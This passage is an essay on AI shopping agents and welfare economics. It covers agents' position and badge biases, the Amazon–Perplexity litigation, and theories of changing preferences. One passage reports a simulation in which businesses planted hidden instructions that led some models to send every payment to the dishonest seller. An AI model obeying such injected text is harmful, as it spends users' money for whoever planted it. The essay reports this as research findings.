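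All three main models were more likely to choose products in the top row, but the effect of the column varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product 4.5 per cent of the time if it were in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often if it were in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. The bias also remained when the researchers replaced the page with a plain list of data.

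The table shows how other changes would affect a product that a model chose 10 per cent of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The sponsored label made a product slightly less attractive to the agents, but advertisers may still gain because the label usually comes with a better position. The platform's own badge had a much larger effect. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a seller whose product gained the badge could have charged 138 per cent more without losing sales, or about $100 for a $42 pair of shoes.

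Sellers could influence the agents too. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite one product's description in each category without inventing any features. The product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a mousepad's share by 21.8 points. A company that can cheaply test thousands of descriptions can profit from the few that work this well.

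Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the monetary value of marketing claims. They asked models to choose between two closely matched products, either headphones or coffee machines, and added a one-sentence claim to one product's description. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase is the claim's value to the seller.

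With GPT-4o, the claim that audio experts recommended the headphones was worth 19.8 per cent of the price. The claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen them was worth 12.9 per cent, and a warning that only a few were left was worth 1.6 per cent. If the expert claim worked equally well for running shoes, a pair with it could sell for nearly $96 and still win half the orders against an equivalent $80 pair without it. With a Claude Sonnet model, the expert and customer claims were each worth less than 2 per cent.

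These figures don't prove that the models were gullible, because if 10,000 people really did choose the headphones, that is useful information. When the researchers put the audio experts' recommendation on a coffee machine, it had almost no effect on GPT-4o, so the model was not simply responding to the word "recommended". The figures also partly reflect how sensitive each model is to price. Amazon's Nova Micro barely reacted to price, and with some claims it kept choosing a product that cost more than twice as much as its rival.

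*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation by Microsoft researchers in which AI agents represented both customers and businesses. The simulation had up to 100 customers who wanted particular dishes or repairs, and 300 restaurants or contractors that might supply them. Each customer's agent searched, asked questions, received offers and paid. A purchase had value only if it met all of the customer's requirements, and the customer's benefit was that value minus the price.

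GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave them the three best matches, but did less well when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred cut customers' total benefit by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

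Every model also accepted the first offer it received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, and rarely accepted the third. This does no harm if all the offers are equally good, but an agent that stops at the first will miss a cheaper one that arrives a second later. A restaurant may therefore gain more from replying quickly than from cutting its prices.

All these experiments used artificial shops, and mostly models from 2025 or earlier. Allouah and colleagues found that newer models followed explicit instructions almost perfectly, though GPT-4.1 still failed to choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9 per cent of the time when the saving was small. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that most such research uses queries written by researchers and connects to the models directly rather than through the apps that consumers use. Researchers are still finding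 new biases to test. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), for example, studies the tendency to favour items because of their source.

### When agents' mistakes move prices

Some mistakes are unavoidable even if nobody tries to influence the agent. *An Economy of AI Agents* compares the problem to writing a contract. A shopper can't tell an agent how she would rank every product, just as an employer can't specify in advance what an employee should do in every situation. The agent has to guess the rest, and when it guesses wrong, she gets a product that suits her less well. If enough agents guess wrong, prices can also change for everyone, including people who do their own shopping.

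Prices still reflect what people want if markets are large and the agents' mistakes are independent and average to zero. Suppose a million people each use an agent to buy one of two running shoes, A or B, at the same price, and half of them prefer each. Every agent has a 10 per cent chance of buying the wrong pair. If the mistakes are independent, about 50,000 people who prefer A get B, and about 50,000 who prefer B get A. Sales of each shoe will almost certainly stay within 1,000 of 500,000, the correct figure. The makers learn how many people prefer each shoe, although about 100,000 people have the one they like less.

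Now suppose everyone uses the same model, and it makes mistakes only in favour of A. It still buys the wrong pair for 10 per cent of the people who prefer B. Only 50,000 people get the wrong shoe, half as many as before, but sales of A rise to 550,000 and sales of B fall to 450,000. The maker of A can raise its price and expand its factory, although nobody has come to like its shoes more. Adding another million buyers would not help, because their agents would make the same mistake.

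The paper's examples of this failure are agents with a bias towards certain marketplaces and agents that a third party manipulates. A popular model can also cause it without anyone intending to, even if the model's mistakes average to zero over time. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its bias from the bottom row of the page to the top and shifted substantial demand between products. A seller whose sales collapsed after such an update might mistake the model's new bias for a change in what shoppers like.

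Competition between models reduces the problem if their biases differ. In the same tests, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45 per cent of the time, while the other two chose it about 25 per cent. But using several models doesn't cancel out a bias they share, and all three favoured products in the top row and products with the platform's badge.

The first welfare theorem can fail more completely when AI also handles production. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. A few "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than one for one. If buyers can't reliably tell the mutants from machines that work properly, prices can't direct resources away from them. The mutants multiply, and in every stable outcome the economy's machines only make more machines and people consume nothing.

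The theorem assumes a market for every relevant good, but in the model people can't trade the two kinds of machine separately. The result therefore depends heavily on how well buyers can detect the mutants. A company that noticed its machines were producing nothing it could sell would presumably investigate. But production in the model can stop serving people even if nobody wants that outcome or even makes a mistake about running shoes.

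### How an accurate shortlist can leave a shopper worse off

Guo and colleagues assume away most of these problems. In their model, the AI knows exactly how much each person values quality, considers every product and ranks them honestly. There are three products of different quality. A platform sells two of them, and shoppers can find the third only with the AI's help. Sellers set their prices knowing how people or their agents will choose.

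When the people in the model compare two products, they give too much weight to whichever difference stands out. If the prices differ by a larger ratio than the qualities do, price stands out and they give quality only part of its true weight.

Suppose a shop sells a premium and a basic pair of running shoes, and an assistant then finds a mid-range pair elsewhere. The table shows invented prices and what each pair is worth to one runner.

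| Pair | Worth to her | Price without the assistant | Price with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | $200 | $90 | $80 |
| Middling | $160 | Not on offer | $55 |
| Basic | $100 | $44 | $35 |

Price stands out in both comparisons she makes, and she gives quality half its true weight. Without the assistant, she compares the premium pair with the basic one. The premium pair's extra quality is worth $100 to her but feels like $50, which is still more than the $46 difference in price. She buys the premium pair, which is worth $110 more to her than it costs.

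The assistant correctly ranks the premium pair first and the middling pair second, and shows her both. The premium pair costs $25 more, and its extra quality is now worth $40 but feels like $20, so she buys the middling pair. She gains $105, whereas the premium pair would have gained her $120 at its new price. She is $5 worse off than before, even though both of the shop's pairs became cheaper and the best choice was at the top of her list.

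Guo and colleagues call this an alignment paradox, and show that it can occur when sellers set prices strategically. It affects only some shoppers. When the platform stocks the best and worst products, the assistant always increases consumers' total surplus, because prices fall and some shoppers switch from the worst product to a better one. But an honest ranking does not guarantee that every shopper benefits, because what a shopper buys also depends on what appears next to the best option.

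An agent would have avoided this mistake by buying the premium pair. But sellers also adjust their prices in response to agents. Shoppers who give too much weight to price force sellers to keep prices down, and an agent that values quality correctly removes that pressure. Suppose the three products have qualities of 2.5, 0.7 and 0.5, the platform stocks the best and the worst, and people shopping alone give quality half its true weight. By the model's formulas, introducing an agent raises the price of the best product by about 76 per cent and reduces consumers' total surplus by about a quarter, even though the agent gives everyone the product that is best for them at the new prices.

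Consumers can also gain from the agent if the middle product is good enough that competition from it outweighs the loss of price pressure. The platform's interests may differ from theirs. Where the model yields a result, a platform that must choose between the two kinds of AI does at least as well with an agent, and stocks the two better products to collect commission on both. Yet this choice can leave both the platform and consumers worse off than with no AI.

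This is theory, and no one has tested it on real shoppers. It also omits much that an agent might do well, such as saving people time. But it shows that an agent can act perfectly on a person's preferences at the prices it finds, while the widespread use of such agents makes those prices worse for her.

### Choice engines

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more hopeful. In *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), he argues that AI could save people money and time, and protect their health, when they lack information or give too little weight to future costs. A runner might choose $60 shoes that last 200 miles over $95 shoes that last 400 because she looks only at the price. An AI choice engine could show her that the cheaper pair costs 30 cents a mile and the more expensive pair about 24.

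Sunstein would leave people free to reject the advice, since they care about different things. The runner may want new shoes more often, or may not have $95 this month. Sunstein also warns that self-interested companies could use the same technology to exploit people's mistakes, and that AI may have biases of its own. The experiments on position and badges support his warning about AI's biases.

There is good evidence that some agents resist crude marketing. In the Microsoft simulation, businesses used fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals, and hidden text instructing agents to choose them. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-4o and two smaller models were much more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often led them to send every payment to the dishonest business. In tests by Buecheler and colleagues, a claim that stock was running low had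 no more effect than a 2 per cent price cut on any model for which they could draw conclusions. Marketers have long used such claims to hurry human buyers, though the study had no human group for comparison.

An agent can also compare many products without tiring, and sellers who know this may have to offer better value. Even an agent's mistakes can sometimes help consumers. According to *An Economy of AI Agents*, Dai and Koh (2024) show that distorted choices can lower prices enough to leave consumers better off overall. For example, agents that gave slightly too much weight to price might buy a few people the wrong shoes but make shoes cheaper for everyone.

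An agent can resist advertisements and still fail to serve the user. If it discounts a sponsored label but trusts an "Overall Pick" badge, it shifts influence from advertisers to the platform. Sellers will also keep looking for wording that sways agents. The best protection may be an agent that the user pays for, that has no stake in what she buys, and that can compare many shops, though it is useful only if the shops give it access.

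### Whether a platform may shut agents out

The main legal dispute over this question concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Its optional assistant is an agent that can shop on Amazon from the user's account. Amazon told Perplexity before the browser's release that it did not allow this, and sued in November 2025. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity had declined to label its traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports Perplexity's reply that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising and upselling.

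In March 2026 a judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken anti-hacking laws, and barred its agents from Amazon's systems. She was concerned, among other things, that private user data was being transferred to Perplexity's servers. That concern is reasonable even if Amazon also wanted to protect its advertising, because an agent working inside a customer's account may see their address and everything they have bought.

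An appeals court lifted the ban on Perplexity's shopping agent on 4 August. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the agent sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Because only the user's browser contacts Amazon, the court treated the agent as a tool and the user as the one entering the site. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), which describes Amazon's second defeat, in September.

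This reasoning treats the purchase as the user's own act. That may be the right way to apply a law against hacking, but it doesn't show that the purchase expresses her preferences. She can control whether the agent goes to Amazon without controlling how it chooses there. The agent's instructions come from Perplexity's servers, and any bias in Perplexity's model would affect what she buys.

The ruling is also narrow. The court said it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and it left open what would happen if a company's own servers contacted a shop directly. Ropes & Gray note that shops can still sue for breach of contract if their terms forbid agents, and can use technical measures to detect and block them. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 21 September Amazon had blocked Meta's Muse from its store and filed an amended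 complaint. The complaint accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. If the claim concerns how those servers communicate with Amazon, the accusation could matter a great deal, because the August decision depended on that point.

Amazon also runs its own shopping agents. Its Buy for Me feature places orders with outside shops on a customer's behalf, and Guo and colleagues report that the wider programme covers more than 100 million products from over 400,000 merchants. In their model, when a platform stocks the best and worst products, an honest assistant that also shows people an outside seller's product always lowers the platform's profit. A platform that controls the agent can at least decide which outside products people see and on what terms, which may be why it would send its own agent to other shops while keeping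 other companies' agents out. A shopper whose own agent is kept out has to compare the shops herself or rely on agents that each work for one of them.

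## Which preferences should count when preferences change

Even a perfectly loyal shopping agent would need to know which of its user's preferences to serve when they change. If a woman has come to prefer evenings with an AI companion to evenings with friends, an agent that plans her evenings could serve either preference, and her spending can't show which is better for her. Philosophers and economists have proposed several standards for choosing between old and new preferences. All of them face serious objections, partly because similar changes in preference can have very different causes.

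### Two ways of life

Suppose three women leave life in a small town (A) for life in a city (B). The contented woman always prefers the place where she lives, and the restless woman always prefers the other place. The persuaded woman preferred the town until a property company's chatbot led her to prefer the city, and she still prefers it after moving. In the table, earlier preferences are those each woman had in the town before anyone tried to influence her, and later preferences are those she has in the city.

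| Standard | Contented | Restless | Persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier preferences | A | B | A |
| Later preferences | B | A | B |
| Agreement of both | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Informed preferences | Unclear if she knows she would like either | Unclear if she knows she would regret either | A if the chatbot misled her, otherwise probably B |
| Preferences about her own preferences | Whichever place she would rather be fond of | Perhaps only that she were less restless | B if she welcomes her new taste, A if she wishes she could lose it |
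| Objective wellbeing | Whichever life is better for her | Whichever life is better for her | Whichever life is better for her |

The top three rows give the same answers for the contented woman and the persuaded woman, though only one of them dealt with a seller. A standard that compares only rankings can't detect the seller's influence.

Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, raises a different problem with the example of a restless woman who will wish she were single if she marries and wish she were married if she doesn't. He argues that we risk contradiction if we use preferences to decide which life is better for a person and also use desires to decide how good each life is. The woman's desire for the other life is unmet whether or not she marries, which suggests that the two lives are equally good for her. Yet whichever life she lives, she ranks the other higher.

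### The standards and their objections

Judging by earlier preferences protects people from sellers, because a company can't improve its record by changing what its customers want. But by this standard a heavy gambler who loses his taste for betting is worse off, since he now lives without what he had valued most. The standard also has no natural starting date, because earlier preferences were shaped by something too. Herbert Gintis, an American economist who studied how economies form tastes, complained that welfare economics counts a person as better off if he would have chosen his present position in the previous period. Such a person need not be happier, more secure "or even alive", Gintis wrote in a passage that Albert and Hahnel quote.

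Later preferences draw on more experience. A woman who has moved from one city to another can compare them better than she could before. But anyone who can change her preferences can then cite her satisfaction as proof that the change was good for her. Mariqueo-Russell argues in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* that desire-based theories should take account of how strong a desire is on average and how long a person holds it. This would stop a passing craving from outweighing a lifelong ambition, but it would also give great weight to a taste that a company had instilled in an eight-year-old and kept alive for fifty years.

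One way to avoid taking sides is to accept only the conclusions that both sets of preferences support, as Dixit and Norman did for advertising. This rule is cautious, but it yields no conclusion about any of the three women. It also favours thorough persuasion. If the chatbot had failed to give the woman a lasting taste for the city, the move would have been bad for her by both her earlier and her later preferences. Because it succeeded, the move is bad by her earlier preferences but good by her later ones, so the rule yields no judgement against the company.

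The economist John Harsanyi wanted to count the preferences a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for making choices. He also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those from sadism or envy. The philosopher Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences".

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) developed a method that relies less on guesses about what people would want in ideal conditions. They count option A as better for a person than option B if she never chooses B when A is available, however the options are presented. Suppose a woman would pay up to $20 for a book she sees in a plain list and up to $60 after a chatbot recommends it. If she buys it for $15, she gains between $5 and $45, so the purchase is good for her by either valuation. If she pays $40, the result lies between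 a loss of $20 and a gain of $20, so the method cannot determine whether the purchase is good for her. Analysts can discard a choice if they have evidence that she misunderstood her options. If she would pay $60 only because the chatbot falsely told her that the book was going out of print, they would use the $20 figure and count the $40 purchase as a loss.

Laundering works well when there is a mistake to remove. But if the chatbot gave her a lasting taste for such books without telling her anything false, more information might not change that taste. Someone also has to decide which choices to discard, and a regulator might be tempted to discard those it disliked. Sugden adds that people may have no coherent preferences even once their mistakes are removed.

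The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. One addict wants to be free of his craving, while another is happy to have it. Frankfurt thought only the happy addict takes the drug of his own free will, though neither may be able to stop. Gintis applied a similar idea to economics. In his account, people have "preferences on preference structures". For example, a man might want to enjoy poetry more because it costs little and its admirers seem to get a great deal from it.

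One standard is to count the preferences people want to have, which explains why a smoker might welcome a tax on cigarettes. But outside influence can shape these preferences about preferences as easily as any others. A gay man whose family has taught him to be ashamed may wish he had different desires, and that wish doesn't deserve more authority than the desires themselves. A companion app might likewise make its user proud of preferring AI company.

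People may also be unsure what kind of person they want to become. Gintis thought it conceivable that psychological tests could one day identify a person's goals for her own character better than she could. Albert and Hahnel warn against building a theory of welfare on this idea, because people have a right to choose what kind of people they become. The idea is less remote when a company holds years of someone's conversations and might claim to know what she really wants.

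Objective accounts avoid the problem of shifting preferences by defining welfare in terms of things that are good for people whether or not they want them, such as health, friendship and knowledge. On these accounts, a change in preferences can be bad even if the person welcomes it, and good even if a seller caused it. But a list of such goods is little help with ordinary purchases, such as whether Ana, in the earlier example, was better off with coffee or tea. It can also imply that a life is better for someone who rejects it before trying it, after trying it and with full information. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, argues that a public standard of welfare should, as far as is reasonable, include what each person wants for herself and reflect the importance she gives it. A fixed list with fixed weights would often fail to do this.

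### Adaptive preferences

People sometimes stop wanting what they can't have. The social theorist Jon Elster called such preferences adaptive and compared them to the fox in the fable, who concludes that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox changes his mind without intending to or noticing. Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to live with one's limits, as someone might take up chess after a knee injury ends her football career.

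Elster also suggested a way to tell habit from learning. Suppose the woman who has come to prefer the city moves back to the town. If she soon prefers the town again, she had probably just got used to city life. If she still prefers the city, she may have learned something about it that she couldn't have known before.

Amartya Sen used adaptive preferences to argue against measuring welfare by satisfaction. In a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did. Widows were among the most deprived people there, and Sen thought they had learned not to see their condition as a reason for complaint. Martha Nussbaum described a woman in Kerala who had carried bricks for decades and accepted that men earned more and that only men could move up to better-paid work. Both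 philosophers preferred to assess welfare by what people are able to do and be. Nussbaum listed ten central capabilities, which include bodily health, education and control over one's surroundings.

The philosopher Uma Narayan objects that outsiders can be too quick to see adaptation. Women who accept an unfair arrangement may understand it well and be making the best bargain open to them. An outsider who mistakes their acceptance for a distorted preference may ignore what they say would help.

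Adaptive preferences weaken consumer sovereignty even if no seller has done anything, because markets respond to what people ask for, and people don't ask for things they have given up on. But Elster's account doesn't cover the persuaded woman, who could have stayed in the town, because adaptation in his sense comes from having too few options. A seller can also shape the wants of someone who has plenty of options.

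### Institutions that form tastes

Gintis extended the problem from individuals to whole economies. An economy trains people for its own jobs and habits of spending, and economists then use those people's preferences to judge it. Gintis called this "an arbitrary cut in a system of causal linkages". He compared Alcoholics Anonymous with a steel plant because people need to cooperate to change themselves in some ways, just as they do to make steel. He therefore saw no reason to judge institutions only by how well they supply goods.

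Economists usually praise an economy in which supply closely matches what people want. Albert and Hahnel point out that this match is a real achievement if producers adjust to wants, but may show only that the system is stable if people adjust their wants to whatever producers offer. Robert Pollak, an economist who worked on changing tastes, similarly concluded that if tastes are flexible enough, the theorem that markets give people what they want may only reflect the fact that "people come to want what they get".

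Bowles identified five ways in which markets and other institutions can shape preferences:

- They affect how people interpret a choice, so that people may choose differently from the same options when a market presents them.
- Payment can change people's other reasons for doing something, such as a wish to feel competent.
- They affect which social norms survive, for instance by changing how much people gain from a good reputation.
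- They set the tasks people do at work, and people carry over attitudes from those tasks to the rest of their lives.
- They affect how children and adults learn their values, including through schools.

Bowles also explained why some buyers and employers have a reason to shape the other party's preferences deliberately. An employer can't specify in a contract exactly how hard an employee will work, so it gains if she comes to believe in hard work, and it has years in which to encourage that belief. A grocer who sells her an apple has little to gain from her character and no time to influence it. A companion app that talks to the same person every day is more like the employer than the grocer.

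### When changing tastes still allow a consistent ranking

The German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker asked whether welfare economics could still work when tastes change. He answered that adaptation makes a consistent ranking possible. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) calls preferences adaptive if people value a situation more highly, compared with the alternatives, when they live in it than when they live in another. The contented woman's preferences are adaptive, and he calls the restless woman's anti-adaptive.

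Suppose both women give the town 10 points and the city 12 before allowing for where they live. The contented woman then adds 3 points to her current home. While she lives in the town, she gives it 13 points and the city 12, so left to herself she would stay. If she gave the city 14 points instead of 12 before that addition, she would move. Once there, she would give the city 17 points and the town 10, and she would not want to go back.

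The restless woman scores any place 3 points lower while she lives there. She leaves the town, which scores 7, for the city, which scores 12. Once she lives in the city, its score falls to 9 and the town's rises to 10, so she moves back. Each move is an improvement by her preferences at the time, but she ends up where she began, so a measure that counted both moves as progress would be useless.

Von Weizsäcker therefore considers improvement paths, which are series of changes in what a person consumes. At each step she likes her new situation at least as much as the one she has just left, by the preferences she has at that moment, and the path ends with a definite gain. He proves that if no such path ever returns to its starting point, a single scale can rank all the bundles of goods she might consume. One bundle ranks above another exactly when an improvement path leads from the lower bundle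 to the higher one. The proof also assumes that more of everything is better, that small changes don't cause sudden reversals of preference, and that a person with a given budget will eventually settle on the same purchases whatever tastes she started with. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014) he makes the stronger claim that improvement paths never return to their starting point if and only if preferences are adaptive.

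Pollak had already raised the best objection, in response to von Weizsäcker's earlier work. A man who doesn't smoke would refuse to start smoking three packs a day, but he might enjoy half a pack. Once used to that, he might prefer a whole pack, and so on until he reaches three. Every step is an improvement by his tastes at the time, so three packs a day ranks above not smoking. Pollak thought the man had failed to understand how habits form.

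Von Weizsäcker assumes that people would choose a series of improvements over staying put, even if they knew their tastes would change along the way. The smoker is a counterexample if he would have refused the whole series in advance. The woman who bought a cheap coffee grinder and later wanted a $700 espresso machine may be another. If she preferred each purchase to keeping her money, she improved her position at every step, but she might still have refused the whole series at the start. A seller who chooses the order of its offers has a reason not to ask her about the whole series in advance.

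The theory also stays within what von Weizsäcker calls normative individualism. Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, describes this as judging policies only by how far they satisfy citizens' wants. By that standard, the smoker's new wants can't count for less. Von Weizsäcker also argues that institutions can't be stable or legitimate unless preferences are adaptive. Sen's widows are a reason to doubt that stability implies legitimacy, because an unjust institution can be very stable when people have stopped complaining.

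### How one wrong price compounds

Albert and Hahnel found that the first welfare theorem still holds when people foresee exactly how today's activities will change their later tastes, provided nothing else is wrong with the economy. Someone might, for example, take piano lessons partly to enjoy concerts later. Under these conditions, a market economy can help people acquire the tastes they want as well as the goods.

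A single wrong price changes the conclusion. Suppose concert tickets cost more than it costs society to provide them, because one company controls the venues. Ordinary theory predicts that people will buy fewer tickets, say 80 instead of 100. But people who expect concerts to stay expensive will also take fewer piano lessons, since there is less point in learning to love something they can't afford. They then enjoy concerts less, and sales might fall to 75 one year and 65 in a later year. Albert and Hahnel prove that the gap between actual and ideal production is larger than ordinary theory predicts and grows over time. They call the accompanying change in people "self-warping", though each person acts sensibly given the price.

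People may also fail to notice the loss if they adapt without realising it or forget that they once might have become music lovers. They will then think the few concerts on offer are enough, and an economist who takes their present tastes as given will reach the same conclusion.

The same reasoning should apply in reverse to something that is too cheap. If an app harms its users' friendships and its price doesn't reflect that harm, people will cultivate a taste for the app and let their taste for other people's company fade. In *The Growth Imperative*, Hahnel later used biased institutions and changing preferences to argue that market economies have an unhealthy tendency to grow.

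The theorems give the direction of the effect but not its size. They assume that people have perfect foresight and live for ever, and they measure the gap in quantities of goods, so a large gap might do little harm to anyone's wellbeing. They also concern tastes that people change through their own choices. If a seller changes a buyer's tastes, the seller has affected the buyer other than through prices, so the result that markets remain efficient no longer applies.

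### Two proposals for economies with advanced AI

In Perrier's theorem, discussed earlier, a self-formed preference is worth more than an induced one. In a second paper, Perrier describes more precisely what goes wrong when one party influences another. Under the second welfare theorem, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing money and then letting people trade, if certain conditions hold. One condition that economists rarely mention is that people's preferences don't change between receiving the money and spending it.

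Suppose a government gives a pensioner $1,000 because it expects her, at current prices, to spend it on heating. Before she does, a chatbot makes her passionate about online bingo. She spends the money in the way that best satisfies her new preferences, and every market works as it should, but the outcome is not the one the government planned.

Perrier models preference formation as a function that turns a person's experiences into a ranking of options. A manipulation externality occurs when someone else's action changes this function, so that she now prefers another option she can afford to the one she would have chosen. The change counts only if nobody has anticipated it, priced it, compensated her for it or governed it by a system of rights. Changes that come from her own learning or from public information don't count.

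Ordinary remedies for externalities work badly when a company changes what people want. If factory smoke dirties a woman's washing, economists can ask how much she would pay for clean air and tax the factory accordingly. But a company that changes her preferences also changes how she would answer such a question. She may say she lost nothing, so nobody knows what tax to charge.

It is unclear whether the definition covers content tailored to shift someone's tastes, which Perrier mentions, because such content could be just another experience that goes into an unchanged recipe. The definition also doesn't cover influence that makes a person more attached to something she already buys, because she still makes the same choice at existing prices, but a company could use that attachment to raise its price later. Regulators would have to infer the recipe from behaviour, and the same behaviour could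 come from learning or from manipulation.

Perrier's first theorem has a related gap. It compares outcomes only under the same set of institutions, including the rules on manipulation. Perrier acknowledges that an outcome can be efficient under one set and worse than what another set would allow. A market with weak protections against manipulation could therefore count as efficient even if everyone would be better off with stronger ones.

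*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* starts from what people are able to do, as Sen and Nussbaum did. It defines value as a lasting improvement in people's capability to flourish, compared with what would have happened otherwise. A person's ability to refuse, leave and revise her own ends is part of that value, so an AI system that satisfies her wants while making her less able to reconsider them does her some harm. The theory also sets a minimum for these abilities, and other benefits can't make up for falling below it. An app that gave its users enormous pleasure would still fail to meet that minimum if they couldn't stop using it.

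The proposal can distinguish the persuaded woman from the contented one without deciding whether the town or the city is better. The distinction would depend on whether the persuaded woman knew what the chatbot was doing, could have ended the conversations and can still move back. The proposal also requires more evidence from owners whose systems are better at changing what people want. Purchases and hours of use are less reliable evidence of how those systems' users are doing, so the owners need more independent measures.

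The theory contains no equations, and it leaves the minimum standards and the weights for everything above them to public debate. Exit is the easiest part to measure, since researchers can count how many people try to leave a service and how many succeed. The ability to revise one's ends is much harder to observe. The woman with the AI companion could cancel her subscription in two minutes, but she hasn't thought of doing so for a year. She may be satisfied with her life or no longer able to imagine another, and she would behave the same way in either case.

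## Defending markets by opportunity instead of preference satisfaction

The behavioural economist Sugden tries to defend markets without deciding which of a person's preferences should count. *The Community of Advantage* (2018) expands on the version of consumer sovereignty in his 2004 paper. On his account, markets are valuable because they let people make whatever trades they and others might agree to. Unstable preferences don't undermine this argument, because it doesn't rely on preferences to measure success. It is less clear whether the argument holds when a seller has caused the instability.

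In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden takes the word "sovereign" literally. A sovereign states her will and her subjects obey, without an observer first deciding how much weight her preference deserves. Producers in a competitive market likewise supply whatever people want and will pay for, even if those people have no reason for wanting it.

### The rational agent inside the person

Experiments have shown that people's choices vary with details that seem irrelevant, such as the order of a list. Many behavioural economists respond by trying to work out what people would choose with full information, attention and enough self-control. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, want policies that make people better off "as judged by themselves", and they treat these error-free choices as the person's own judgement.

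In his overview of the book *The community of advantage*, Sugden (2019) objects that this approach assumes a rational agent inside each person, who deals with the world through an imperfect psychological shell. He finds no good evidence for such an agent. If we could strip away the shell, we might find no consistent preferences underneath.

Lyons and Sugden (2023), in *Transactional fairness in consumer markets*, illustrate the problem with an insurance policy that British car dealers sell alongside new cars. More than 90 per cent of buyers get it as an add-on from the dealer, although similar cover usually costs much less elsewhere. Excitement and sales pressure may lead people to buy insurance they don't really want, or boredom with financial matters may later stop them from buying insurance they do want. Psychologists can explain both choices without calling either one a mistake.

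The same goes for the woman who would pay three times as much for a book after a chatbot recommended it. If neither amount is her true valuation, we can't object that the chatbot distorted her true valuation.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's method discards choices that rest on a misunderstanding. Bernheim denies that the method needs an inner agent, because it corrects only errors of fact or logic. Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, accepts this in easy cases, such as when a woman picks a box of pears because she misremembers it as containing bananas. He disputes a harder case, an experiment in which people valued the same investment twice, once from its final payout and once from its rate of return. When people who didn't understand compound interest gave two different values, Bernheim and his co-authors treated the one based on the payout as correct.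 Sugden replies that the two descriptions are like two languages, and neither is more correct. But most people save to spend the money later, and the payout is the amount they will have to spend, so there is some reason to trust the value based on it.

### Choosing before knowing what one will want

Sugden writes for citizens deciding which institutions would serve them, not for a planner maximising welfare. This makes him a contractarian, meaning that he judges arrangements by whether each person has reason to agree to them. He compares the citizen to a 30-year-old choosing a pension. She doesn't know whether at 70 she will want a world cruise, care for dementia, or a large bequest to a home for stray dogs. She can still see that a larger pension is better than a smaller one, other things being equal, and a financial adviser can tell her so without judging what matters in her life.

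The analogy works because money is useful for almost any purpose she might later have. It also assumes that the pension company has no influence over those purposes. Suppose the company also ran an AI companion that spent years encouraging her to want the company's cruises. She would still prefer the larger pension, but whatever its size, she would also worry about the company shaping what she wants to spend it on.

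### The Opportunity Criterion

In *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, Sugden (2016) states the idea precisely for an economy in which people trade existing goods, including money. Each person i chooses one trade from an opportunity set, Oᵢ. A trade, qᵢ, lists how much of each good she gains or gives up. A combination of trades, q = (q₁, …, qₙ), is feasible if the gains and losses of each good add up to zero. One trade beats another if it leaves the person with more money and the same amount of everything else.

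An economy meets the Opportunity Criterion if:

1. the trades people choose are feasible together, so that markets clear; and
2. for every feasible q that includes some qᵢ outside Oᵢ, there is a person j for whom a trade in Oⱼ beats qⱼ.

If a workable combination of trades is not on offer, at least one person who would take part in it must already have a plainly better deal available.

Suppose Ana has ten bags of coffee and $60, Ben has two bags and $60, and both can buy or sell coffee at $4 a bag. Ben chooses to buy three bags and Ana to sell three, so the market clears. Ana can't sell Ben three bags for $9, but she can sell three for $12. Ben can't buy three bags from Ana for $15, but he can buy three for $12. In general, if Ana sold Ben x bags for y dollars, she would have a better trade available when y is less than 4x, and he would have one when y is more than 4x. When y equals 4x, the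 trade itself is available. The market therefore meets the criterion.

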